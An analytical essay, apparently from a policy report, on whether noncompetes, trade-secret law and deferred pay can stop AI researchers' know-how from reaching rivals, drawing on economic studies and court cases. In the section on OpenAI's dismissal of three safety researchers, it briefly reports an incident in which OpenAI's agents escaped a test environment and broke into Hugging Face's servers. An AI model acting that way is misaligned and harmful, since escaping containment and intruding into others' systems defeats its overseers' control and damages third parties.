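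In July 2015 Hawaii did the opposite of Michigan and banned noncompetes in new contracts at technology businesses, along with clauses that forbid departing employees to recruit their former employer's staff. Balasubramanian and colleagues compared Hawaii's technology workers with workers in its other industries and with technology workers in other states, then combined the two comparisons. They used unemployment insurance records through early 2017. The ban raised mobility by 11% and the monthly pay of new hires by about 4%. Average pay for all the industry's workers rose by only 0.7%.

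The difference in pay makes sense because people hired before July 2015 kept their old contracts. But an 11% rise in mobility in under two years seems surprisingly large, since most technology staff must still have had their old clauses in 2017. The measure also includes everyone who left an employer for any reason, and Hawaii is a small state with few rival employers nearby. The study is good evidence that a ban makes it easier for ordinary technology workers to change jobs, but the exact figure may not apply elsewhere.

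Hawaii's ban may also have helped people start companies. *Noncompete Reform Research Note* (2023), from the American policy group EIG, attributes a 10.2% rise in the number of technology establishments to the ban. Oregon's reform, which freed only low-paid workers, had no statistically significant effect on the number of establishments. Britain's proposed salary threshold would likewise not free the best-paid people.

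The study of 30 states covers a longer period, 1991 to 2008. Eight years after starting a job in a state with average enforcement, technology workers had held about 8% fewer jobs and earned 4.6% less in total than similar workers who started in a state that did not enforce noncompetes. *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility* (Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz, 2025) found that stricter enforcement lowered pay and mobility even for workers across the state border.

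### Patents, research budgets and riskier projects

In theory, noncompetes could either help or harm research. A company has less reason to pay for research if it expects staff to leave with the results, so a noncompete may encourage it to invest. But people who change jobs also spread ideas that other companies build on.

Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, scored each state on how easily employers could enforce a noncompete. After an average-sized increase in that score, listed companies spent 10.4% more on research and development, but the number of patents in the state, weighted by how often later patents cited them, fell by 16–18%. The fall grew over ten years. The data cover 73 changes in state law between 1991 and 2014, about nine in ten of which came from court rulings. The main estimates compare 15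 states in the years around their first change with 11 states whose law never changed.

The drop in patents more likely reflects a real loss of innovation than companies keeping ideas secret because they trust their noncompetes. The researchers checked this by looking at drugs and medical devices, which companies nearly always patent because competitors can easily take them apart and copy them. Patents fell there too, although that estimate is less certain. Listed companies also did not become noticeably more likely to mention valuable trade secrets in their annual reports.

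Reinmuth and Rockall reached a similar result using their own record of law changes. They report that corporate patenting fell by about 14% within five years of a typical increase in enforceability, and by 32% in younger technical fields, including much of software. AI is a young field, so the 32% figure is probably more relevant to it. They also report that average productivity at listed companies fell by about 6%. The American Economic Association published their data and code in 2026.

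The two teams differ widely on how much inventors' mobility fell. Reinmuth and Rockall report that the share changing employers dropped by 31% after five years. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei estimate a fall of only 3.5%. They attribute much of the apparent decline to the data, because patents show a move only if the inventor patents again afterwards, so fewer moves are recorded when patenting falls. They simulated inventors who changed jobs at a steady 8% a year and counted how many of those moves would appear in patent records. That count also fell, and subtracting its decline removed about two thirds of the drop they had first found. The same problem could have inflated the original Michigan estimate, though probably not by much, because patenting in Michigan kept pace with a weighted mix of the comparison states until 1995.

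If the 3.5% is right, it is hard to see how so few lost moves could reduce patenting by 16–18%. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei do offer some evidence that mobility and patenting are linked, since enforcement reduced patenting most in the technologies where it reduced mobility most. Patents that cited other American companies' work fell more than patents that did not, although over the full ten years that difference could be due to chance. Fewer start-ups may explain some of the rest, since patents by start-ups fell about twice as steeply as those of other companies.

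Fewer studies have looked at what kind of research companies choose. According to Johnson and colleagues, Conti (2014) used changes in the law in Texas and Florida and concluded that stronger enforcement led companies to take on riskier projects. They contrast this with Xiao (2022), who used a broader set of law changes but studied only the medical device industry. Xiao found that stricter enforcement encouraged inventions that built on existing knowledge and discouraged those that departed from it. Reinmuth and Rockall also found a larger fall in patenting, of about 21%, when they gave more weight to novel patents. Most of the newer evidence therefore goes against Conti. But a company could start riskier projects and still produce fewer novel inventions, because risky projects often fail and fewer people arrive with ideas from outside.

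Economists treat the slower spread of ideas as a harm, but it is the aim of a laboratory or government that restrains people to keep know-how from a rival. These studies give some reason to think that such restraints do slow the spread. They also suggest a drawback for the employer, since companies that could keep their staff more easily produced fewer patents themselves, despite spending more on research.

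### How much carries over to AI researchers

None of these studies measured know-how directly. A patent records an invention that a company chose to disclose, so it leaves out most of what a researcher learns from failed training runs. A job change shows only that a person had the chance to pass something on.

A bigger problem is that the patent studies can date a move only roughly, often to the midpoint between two patents that may be years apart. Someone who sits out a twelve-month noncompete and then joins the rival looks much the same in these data as someone who moves at once. But if know-how loses half its value every six months, the wait has already kept three quarters of that value from the rival. A noncompete that barely changes how often people move could therefore still achieve most of what an AI laboratory wants from it. To measure this, economists would need exact starting dates,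 which the studies above lack.

Recent research on AI staff does not show how well noncompetes hold back knowledge. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) uses differences in how strictly American states enforce noncompetes to help isolate the effects of hiring AI workers. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) maps AI workers' moves between companies to see whether a company's place in that network helps predict its later performance. It assumes that people carry tacit knowledge with them, which is the assumption a laboratory would want to test.

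The typical inventor in these studies was also much easier to replace than a leading AI researcher. A rival determined to hire a particular person can pay them to wait, cover their legal costs, or offer them the same job in a place where the noncompete can't be enforced. The Michigan evidence suggests that people with the most contacts are the most willing to move to such places. Even a few such moves could matter, because one person who has overseen several large training runs may be worth more to a rival than dozens of average hires.

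All the moves in these studies were within one country, where people need no visa and can keep their language and profession. Moving abroad is harder for most people, so enforcing noncompetes nationally might push out fewer researchers than enforcing them in Michigan did. Staff of a joint project are an exception, because many would go home anyway. If the host country enforced noncompetes and their home countries did not, the noncompetes would mainly restrain those who stayed, and would give them a reason to leave too.

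## Trade-secret law

Employers in California cannot use noncompetes, and elsewhere the clauses usually expire within a year or two. Trade-secret law generally lets researchers accept any job but forbids them to take, reveal or use their old employer's secrets. This duty lasts until the information becomes public or loses its value. That suits an AI laboratory better than a fixed period, because it doesn't have to guess how long a secret will matter. To enforce the duty, however, the employer has to notice a breach and prove it.

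### What an employer has to prove

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA), the main American statute for civil cases, an employer has to show that it had a trade secret and took reasonable measures to protect it, and that the defendant improperly acquired, disclosed or used it. Other countries apply similar tests because members of the World Trade Organization have agreed to protect undisclosed business information.

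Almost any information can qualify as a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors do not know it and cannot easily work it out. When Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued OpenAI in 2025, it listed as trade secrets the source code and training process of its Grok model, the design of its computing clusters, its methods for cabling and cooling data centres, and the prices it paid suppliers, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden.

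A company's protection of its secrets has to be reasonable, but it can have gaps. xAI pointed to confidentiality agreements, limits on who could open the code, and monitoring of unusual downloads. Departing staff also signed a certificate that they had returned or deleted everything. Prosecutors accused Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets for China. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that his lawyers called Google's protection inadequate because more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied, but the jury convicted him after three hours.

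Improper conduct includes theft and bribery, but also breaking a duty of confidence. A researcher who properly learned a secret on the job therefore breaks the law by passing it on to a new employer. A rival may lawfully make the same discovery through its own experiments or by studying a product it bought. In 2026 a federal appeals court threw out a $40 million verdict because the trial judge had told the jury that the defendant must prove the secrets were lawfully discoverable, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*. That ruling makes it harder for employers to win in the western states, where most American AI companies are.

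### Where a secret ends and skill begins

An employee can breach trade-secret law without copying a file. In 1999 Washington State's Supreme Court ruled against insurance salesmen who had left with client information in their memories, holding that memorising a secret does not make it the employee's own. American and English courts both distinguish specific secrets from general skill, as English courts also do for noncompetes. In Faccenda Chicken v Fowler (1986), the English Court of Appeal allowed a former sales manager to use what he knew of his old employer's customers, prices and delivery routes in a rival business. It reasoned that some information is confidential during a job but becomes part of the employee's own skill and knowledge once the job ends.

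No court has drawn this line for the training of large AI models, but older cases suggest where it would fall. Suppose a laboratory discovers that its models improve if it scores web pages with a small classifier, throws out the worst 40% and keeps some duplicates. A researcher could explain this recipe from memory in two sentences, but it would probably still be a trade secret because it is specific, cost money to find and gives a rival an immediate benefit. If another company published most of the recipe, only the unpublished part would remain protected.

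Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before training, such as how strongly the model adjusts to each batch of data. The exact values for a particular model can also be a trade secret, but they may not be worth much to a rival. Values tuned for one model often work poorly for another, and a company with enough computing power can search for its own. Knowing how to run that search efficiently is a skill the researcher may use anywhere.

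Trade-secret law has the most difficulty with a researcher's sense of which experiments will fail. Under the official commentary to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which most American states have adopted, a trade secret can include proof that a process will not work. A spreadsheet of 300 failed training runs could therefore qualify. But a researcher who has seen those runs also has hunches about whether the next one will fail, and cannot be expected to repeat mistakes on purpose. An employer could hardly describe those hunches precisely enough to sue over them.

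Courts increasingly require a plaintiff to identify its secrets in enough detail for the defendant to respond. UCLA professor John Villasenor, cited by Beck Reed Riden, argues that a company cannot simply assert that whatever its algorithm does is its secret. Trade-secret law therefore protects files and specific secrets, if the employer can prove its case, but leaves most know-how with the researcher.

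### What the American statute allows a judge to order

Before 2016, American companies sued over trade secrets mostly under state law, while federal prosecutors could bring criminal charges. The Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) let companies sue in federal court and left the state laws in place. A company that wins can recover its losses and the defendant's gains, or a reasonable royalty. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the judge can add up to twice that amount. In extraordinary cases, a judge can order officers to seize the stolen material before the defendant knows about the lawsuit. A company that sues in bad faith may have to pay the other side's legal fees. Such awards are rare, but OpenAI asked for one in its answer to xAI's complaint.

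As in noncompete disputes, employers usually want an injunction more than money, and Congress limited that remedy to protect employees. A judge may not use a DTSA injunction to stop someone from taking a job. The judge may put conditions on the new job, but must base them on evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret, "and not merely on the information the person knows". The order also may not conflict with a state law against restraints on working in a lawful trade, such as California's.

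For example, if a researcher wrote to her new manager promising to bring her old laboratory's data filter, a judge could keep her off data work for six months. Without that message or similar evidence, the judge could not restrict her under the DTSA, even if she had memorized the filter.

### Inevitable disclosure

Under the inevitable-disclosure doctrine, some state courts can bar an employee from a new job they could not do without relying on the old employer's secrets, even if nobody has shown that they took any secrets or intend to.

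The leading case is PepsiCo v. Redmond (1995). William Redmond ran PepsiCo's business in California and knew its pricing, marketing and distribution plans for the coming year. In November 1994 he accepted a job at Quaker Oats, which owned Gatorade and was about to acquire Snapple. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no noncompete. PepsiCo argued that he would be unable to plan Gatorade's year without thinking about what PepsiCo intended to do, though it did not claim that he had taken documents. The federal appeals court in Chicago, applying Illinois law, agreed with PepsiCo and upheld an order that kept him out of the job until May 1995. The judges were less willing to trust his promise to keep PepsiCo's secrets because he had misled the company about his plans.

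The inevitable-disclosure doctrine is the closest that trade-secret law comes to restraining know-how. If a researcher's know-how loses half its value every six months, a five-month delay like the one in PepsiCo v. Redmond would withhold about 44% of that value. A short order made sense in that case partly because PepsiCo's secrets were plans for a particular year. A researcher's knowledge of training methods isn't tied to a date, so a judge would have less basis for deciding how long an order should last.

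California rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine in Whyte v. Schlage Lock (2002). Douglas Whyte, a vice president of sales at Schlage, left for its competitor Kwikset, and both companies sold to Home Depot. He too had signed a confidentiality agreement but no noncompete. The court held that an order based on inevitable disclosure would turn his confidentiality agreement into a noncompete after the fact, which state policy forbids. Federal judges who apply California law have followed the ruling. An employer in California must show actual wrongdoing or a real threat of it, no matter how similar the new job is.

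This seems the better rule for ordinary employees. Redmond never agreed to a restraint and received nothing for it, whereas someone who signs a noncompete at least has notice. A company in Illinois can still seek such an order under state law, which the DTSA did not replace, but the companies that compete hardest for AI researchers are mostly in California.

### What the AI cases turned on

**Waymo and Uber.** Anthony Levandowski worked from 2009 to 2016 on Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo. As he prepared to leave, he downloaded thousands of project files to his own laptop. He then founded a company that Uber bought within months. Waymo sued Uber in 2017, and Judge William Alsup ordered Uber to keep Levandowski away from work on lidar, the laser sensors that cars use to detect objects, but did not forbid Uber to employ him. Uber later fired Levandowski for refusing to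 cooperate with its investigation. In February 2018, a few days into the trial, Uber settled by giving Waymo shares worth about $245 million.

In the criminal case, Levandowski pleaded guilty to only one of 33 counts, over a document that tracked the team's weekly progress. He admitted that he had meant to use it to benefit himself and Uber. According to the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*, he received an 18-month sentence and had to pay more than $750,000 in restitution. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of the sentence.

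**xAI and its former engineer.** In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted an offer from OpenAI. xAI alleged that he had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account and had admitted stealing secrets. A judge ordered Li to hand over his devices and accounts, and barred him from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its material. OpenAI withdrew the offer. The order is hard to reconcile with the DTSA's protection for people taking new jobs, but it was temporary and was based on evidence of copying, not on Li's expertise.

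The FBI searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, and told him he was the subject of a criminal investigation. Such an investigation can slow the employer's civil case, because someone who faces prosecution may refuse to answer questions about where the files went.

**xAI and OpenAI.** xAI sued OpenAI itself in September 2025, after eight of its engineers and executives had left for OpenAI within a short period. It accused a second engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, of copying code to his own device, and a finance executive of taking its plans for expanding data centres. It also said an OpenAI recruiter had contacted staff over Signal, the encrypted messaging service. OpenAI replied that Li had never worked there and that Fraiture had deleted the files before joining. It asked the court to strike out passages of the complaint about people whom xAI had not accused of taking anything.

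Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026 because xAI had described the actions of its former employees but had not described any misconduct by OpenAI. xAI's early success against Li had also weakened its case. Because he never started his job at OpenAI, nothing suggested that the company had used what he allegedly took.

xAI tried again, and Lin dismissed the suit for good on 15 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that xAI's new allegations concerned OpenAI's questions to Li about his past projects and where he would fit best. Lin considered these a routine part of hiring. She warned that a ruling for xAI could expose any employer that asked candidates about earlier work. The ruling matters for know-how because an interview about past projects is one of the main ways a laboratory finds out what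 a candidate knows, and Lin held that asking is not the same as encouraging theft. A candidate who answers by revealing a secret can still be liable.

If the suit had survived, xAI would have had to show that OpenAI used the material, which is difficult even when there is evidence that a file was copied. In older cases, the product itself often contained evidence of the theft. For instance, a court let the software company Autodesk proceed against a competitor because the competitor's program contained the same bugs as Autodesk's. But nobody can tell by inspecting a language model which laboratory's training method shaped it.

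One substitute is to argue that the rival moved too fast to have developed the technology independently. WeRide, a self-driving car company, won a preliminary injunction in 2019 against a start-up founded by its former chief executive. The start-up had shown advanced driving ability only ten weeks after another former WeRide employee's last day, and an expert testified that nobody could have developed it on their own in that time. Lawyers at Beck Reed Riden think AI companies could try the same argument, but concede that it would be harder because every laboratory improves quickly. The argument is also much stronger against a small newcomer than against a company like OpenAI, which already had most of the necessary ability.

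**Ding and Google.** Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied text from internal documents into a notes application on his work laptop, converted it to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. Meanwhile he was setting up a company in China, and he told investors that it could reproduce Google's technology. Google locked him out of its network only in late 2023, months after the uploads ended, when it learned that he had given a public presentation to investors in China.

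In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. He found that, at most, Ding began wanting to make money from the Chinese government in autumn 2023, months after the copying that prosecutors had charged as theft. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as saying there was "no indication" that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in that government.

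The theft convictions stood, although Ding's lawyers said he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. Theft of trade secrets is complete once someone takes the material with the necessary intent. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years in prison. Ding is appealing his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling.

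All these cases centred on copied files, and none of them was a win for an employer or prosecutor against a researcher who had taken only what they remembered. A prosecutor drew this distinction at Ding's trial, telling the jury that he had wanted more than his own knowledge and experience could get him. The law allows claims over remembered secrets, but the employer would first have to find out what the researcher told new colleagues. Some employers may also have settled such claims privately, leaving no ruling.

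Trade-secret suits are also slow. xAI's suit against OpenAI ended after about nine months, before the sides exchanged evidence. Know-how that loses half its value every six months would have lost about 65% by then. For a laboratory, the law probably helps most by deterring people from copying files, and if they do copy them, a quick court order like the one against Li can limit the damage.

### Reach abroad

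Section 1837 of the federal criminal code (title 18 of the United States Code) determines whether American trade-secret law would apply to a joint project's staff after they return to their home countries. It extends the trade-secret statutes to conduct abroad if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or company, or if someone committed "an act in furtherance of the offense" in the United States.

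A federal appeals court interpreted the second condition broadly in Motorola Solutions v. Hytera Communications (2024). Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, had hired three engineers from Motorola's office in Malaysia, who brought thousands of confidential documents with them, including source code. Hytera used the documents to build radios that it sold around the world. The hiring and copying happened in Asia, but Hytera had promoted the radios at trade shows in the United States. The court held that this promotion met the condition, so Motorola could recover Hytera's profits from sales worldwide. It upheld about $407 million in trade-secret damages, two thirds of which was punitive.

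The ruling gives American laboratories a strong claim against a foreign company that wants American customers, but it helps them less against an individual researcher. A foreign researcher might properly learn a training method while working in the United States, go home, and only then tell a local laboratory about it. The wrongful act, the disclosure, would have happened abroad. It is hard to see how section 1837 would cover that case unless the researcher is a permanent resident or planned the disclosure before leaving, or the laboratory sells the resulting model to Americans. The section would clearly apply if the researcher had uploaded files before flying home.

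An employer that wins in an American court also cannot collect in the United States from a defendant with no assets there. No treaty obliges Chinese or English courts to enforce an American trade-secret judgment. An English court can enforce a foreign award of money as a debt, but generally only if the defendant was in the foreign country when the case began or had agreed to that country's jurisdiction. English law also bars courts from enforcing multiplied damages, and English judges do not enforce foreign trade-secret injunctions. A researcher who had already gone home to London when the suit began could therefore often ignore it, unless their contract accepted American jurisdiction.

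China's courts have become more willing to enforce foreign commercial judgments. But when the Supreme People's Court relaxed its approach in 2022, it excluded judgments on intellectual property and unfair competition, and Chinese law treats trade-secret theft as unfair competition.

The Hytera case shows how much the force of a court order depends on what the defendant has to lose. While the American case continued, Hytera asked a court in Shenzhen to declare that its newer radios did not use Motorola's trade secrets. In April 2024 the American trial judge responded by barring Hytera from selling radios anywhere and fining it $1 million a day until it withdrew the Chinese case. An appeals court suspended the order about two weeks later. Hytera had to take the order seriously because it did business worldwide, but a researcher with a job and a flat in Shenzhen would not have to take such an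 order seriously.

Governments can also punish companies that courts cannot reach. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology; MiraclePlus, the start-up programme that had invested in it; and three linked firms. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious and promised "necessary measures" (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026). Sanctions don't require a trial or the other state's cooperation, but they don't recover what the company has learned.

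The employer can instead sue in the researcher's home country, under that country's law. Such suits can succeed even in China. In 2024 the Supreme People's Court ordered the electric car maker WM Motor to pay the carmaker Geely 640 million yuan, then about $88 million, after nearly 40 Geely managers and engineers had moved to WM and its affiliates. That dispute was between two Chinese companies. A foreign laboratory, or a joint project with no legal existence in China, would have to prove its secrets to a court whose government might want the technology.

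### When confidentiality covers a safety concern

Laboratories use confidentiality rules to protect secrets, but the same rules can keep the public from learning about dangers. A researcher who knows that a model behaves badly usually learned it from internal documents, and an employer can call almost any of them sensitive.

The DTSA protects people from liability under American trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. It also protects them when they disclose a secret in a document filed under seal in a lawsuit. Employers must mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors, and an employer that leaves it out cannot claim extra damages or legal fees from the worker.

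Many safety concerns fall outside that protection. A dangerous capability or a weak test may not break any law, and the people best able to judge it often work at independent evaluators, not in government. The immunity also covers only liability for disclosing the secret and does not stop an employer from dismissing the person who disclosed it.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, drew public attention to this gap. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI-safety organisation. A week later OpenAI said it had parted with the three over a "breach of trust", after an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings were not about safety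 concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of what they had shared.

The researchers dispute this, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also fear that the company's communication about the dismissals has discouraged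 colleagues from disagreeing openly.

Outsiders cannot say who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. OpenAI has a reasonable general argument, since a company that lets evaluators in needs to control what they see, and details of a break-in could help attackers. But a company that invites an evaluator and then dismisses an employee over how he talked to it, without publicly explaining what he did wrong, should expect other staff to become more cautious. This also hurts the evaluation, because METR learns much less if employees are afraid to answer its questions.

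OpenAI dismissed the researchers under its own policies, without a lawsuit, so no judge decided whether the material was secret before they lost their jobs. In a joint project, the immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act would be even weaker, because it covers reports to federal, state and local officials in the United States. A British or Japanese secondee who reported a danger to their own government would need some other protection.

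## Vesting, deferred pay and forfeiture

An employer needs a judge to act against the researcher to enforce a noncompete or win a trade-secret suit, but usually not to withhold deferred pay, because the employer still holds the money. The researcher may leave at any time but loses whatever they have not yet earned.

### How the pay builds up

AI laboratories pay researchers partly in shares, or in units that entitle the holder to part of the company's value. A new hire's grant vests in stages. Under the usual American start-up schedule, nothing vests during the first year, known as the cliff, and then 25% vests at once (Walker, 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*). The rest vests gradually over the next three years. Companies use the cliff to avoid giving stock to people who leave quickly or don't work out (HR Grapevine, 2025).

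Suppose a researcher receives a grant of $8 million on these terms, with monthly vesting after the cliff. She gets nothing if she leaves after eleven months, but keeps $2 million if she leaves after twelve. After two years, $4 million is still unvested, and that amount shrinks every month.

Employers add refresh grants to stop a researcher's unvested pay from shrinking to nothing. If a company grants $2 million every year, with each grant vesting evenly over four years, a long-serving researcher has $5 million unvested just after a refresh and $3 million just before the next one. A rival that replaces unvested pay would therefore spend the least by making its offer just before a refresh.

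Staff of a private company can usually sell vested shares only when the company arranges a sale. One former OpenAI employee, commenting on the 2024 forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, recalled having only occasional chances to sell and said the company had not let staff donate their equity or give it to a colleague. An employer that decides who may take part in these sales has some leverage over staff even after their shares vest.

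### When it pays to leave

Call the researcher's unvested pay U, the rival's sign-on payment S, and the gain in later pay at the rival D. A researcher who cares only about money stays as long as

U ≥ S + D.

For the researcher two years into her grant, U is $4 million. A rival offers S = $3 million, and its salary and share grants would be worth D = $2 million more than she would earn in her present job. Leaving gains her $5 million and costs her $4 million, so she leaves.

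Her laboratory could keep her with an extra grant of $1 million, but the rival could then raise its offer. For any U, a sign-on payment slightly above U − D is enough to hire her, and here U − D is $2 million before the extra grant and $3 million after it. Deferred pay therefore sets a price on hiring her and prevents the move only if no rival will pay it. A government that badly wants a particular person may not care much about the price.

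The rival also has an advantage because the laboratory doesn't know who will get an offer. If the laboratory gives 200 researchers an extra $1 million each in unvested shares, it commits $200 million. A rival that wants five of them has to pay another $5 million to replace the shares they would forfeit. Part of the $200 million may replace salary that the laboratory would have paid anyway, but probably not all of it, since people prefer money they can spend now.

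Researchers may also value private shares below their official price because they can't sell them freely. If our researcher treats her $4 million as worth $3 million, a rival paying cash would need to offer only slightly more than $1 million to sign her. A rise in the laboratory's share price has the opposite effect. If the price doubles, U also doubles, without the laboratory spending any more cash.

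### Offers and vesting since 2025

OpenAI's stock-based pay averages $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees, the highest for any technology start-up in history (Fore, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, February 2026). That comes to about $6 billion, the amount The Wall Street Journal expected the company to spend on stock awards in 2025, according to the news aggregator AllMind. According to the same report, rivals such as Meta and Google were offering some researchers packages worth more than $100 million.

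A package that size is 25 times the unvested pay in the example, and very few researchers could have enough unvested pay to refuse it for financial reasons. Such packages probably also vest over several years, so a researcher who accepts one replaces a few million dollars in unvested pay with a much larger unvested amount, which makes them more expensive for the next employer to hire.

Laboratories have loosened their vesting terms to attract recruits. OpenAI shortened its cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and abolished it that December, and xAI made a similar change in the summer, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Grants still vest over time, despite the headline, and only the initial wait has gone. Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, reports that OpenAI wanted new employees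 to take risks without fearing dismissal before they received any equity. If the $8 million grant vested monthly from the first day, a researcher who left after eleven months would keep about $1.8 million instead of nothing.

Published retention rates are scarce. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. These figures predate the largest offers and don't show how much of the difference comes from pay, since the companies also differ in size, culture and how many people they dismiss. But Meta and OpenAI did not have a reputation for low pay, so pay is unlikely to be the main reason Anthropic kept more of its staff.

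### OpenAI's exit agreements

An employer can also attach conditions to pay that has already vested. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees faced an agreement that forbade them from ever criticising the company and from admitting that the agreement existed (Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the reports). Those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, which was often worth millions of dollars. Some had only a week to decide, according to Gizmodo. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed.

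OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo pointed out that some of the documents reportedly carried his signature. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, later accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to employees about how much he had known.

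OpenAI withdrew the terms within about a week. It told former staff that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also promised to remove the language from its exit papers and released former employees from the promise not to criticise it, except, Quartz reported, where the company had made the same promise in return.

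The exit terms did not change the stay-or-leave condition much, because a researcher who signed could go to a rival and keep the vested shares. Instead, the terms attached a financial penalty to speaking out. It is hard to know how well this worked, since signatories were not allowed to say so. One signatory, who had since sold their shares, wrote that financial penalties had never affected their decisions. They cared more about a reputation for keeping promises, so that laboratories would trust them with confidential information. They also thought that ordinary confidentiality agreements discouraged criticism more than the non-disparagement clause did.

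### Forfeiture for competition in Delaware

A company can use the same kind of condition to discourage people from joining a competitor. Many American companies are incorporated in Delaware and choose its law for their share agreements. Since 2024, Delaware courts have been very willing to enforce these terms.

The leading decision is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Cantor Fitzgerald, L.P. v. Ainslie* (2024). Six partners in the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald, who had worked for its Hong Kong affiliate, resigned in 2010 and 2011 and joined competitors within a year. The partnership agreement promised departing partners part of their money in four annual instalments, each payable only if the partner had not competed before it fell due. A partner who joined a competitor after two years would keep the first two instalments and lose the rest. Cantor Fitzgerald withheld between just under $100,000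 and more than $5 million from each partner.

A lower court had treated the term much like a noncompete and refused to enforce it, largely because four years was too long. The Supreme Court reversed in January 2024. It reasoned that not competing was a condition precedent, something that has to happen before the firm owes the money, so withholding the money did not punish a broken promise. No judge could use the term to order the partners out of their new jobs. The court therefore adopted the employee-choice doctrine, under which a person who leaves voluntarily chooses between the new job and the money, and judges do not ask whether the term is reasonable. They can still refuse to enforce it for unconscionability, bad faith or other extraordinary circumstances.

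In *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge* (December 2024), the Delaware Supreme Court extended this rule to ordinary share awards. Rutledge was a plant manager for a car-parts company on a salary of $109,000. He had agreed to give up his awards if he joined a competitor within nine months of leaving, and to repay the proceeds of any shares he had sold. After he went to a competitor, LKQ demanded eight years of proceeds, which came to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The court applied the rule even though LKQ was seeking money that Rutledge already had. It left open whether judges could intervene if a clawback was so long and so harsh that an unsophisticated employee had no real choice.

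The federal appeals court in Chicago had already rejected LKQ's separate noncompete as too broad under Illinois law, but it then sided with the company on the share agreements, which Delaware law governed. Both sets of terms restricted the same man in similar ways, so the choice of law and the form of the penalty decided the case. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, Illinois judges would have tested both sets of terms for reasonableness under their own state's law.

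A forfeiture term at an AI laboratory adds vested shares to what a researcher could lose by leaving. If the researcher in the example also had $4 million in vested shares under such a term, joining the rival would cost her $8 million and bring her $5 million, so she would stay. The rival could still hire her by raising S to just over $6 million.

### California's answer

California's courts long ago rejected the idea that an employee who forfeits pay by joining a competitor has made a free choice. In *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley Corp* (1965), a man who had qualified for his employer's pension lost it when he joined a competitor less than four months after leaving. The California Supreme Court held that the forfeiture was void under section 16600, the statute that also voids noncompetes. It relied on its reasoning in an earlier case, about a $5,000 payment, that having to pay to compete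 makes a person less free to do so.

This seems more realistic than Delaware's view, because the prospect of losing $5 million can stop a person from taking a job as effectively as a court order. Delaware's rule is better justified for a wealthy departing partner who benefited from other people's forfeitures than for a plant manager.

In 1999 a federal appeals court let IBM enforce a narrow forfeiture of stock-option gains despite section 16600, according to Cooley's *Non-Competes-Stock Option Forfeitures*. That ruling has probably been obsolete since the Edwards decision, and the statute now voids noncompetes "no matter how narrowly tailored", as quoted in Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition*.

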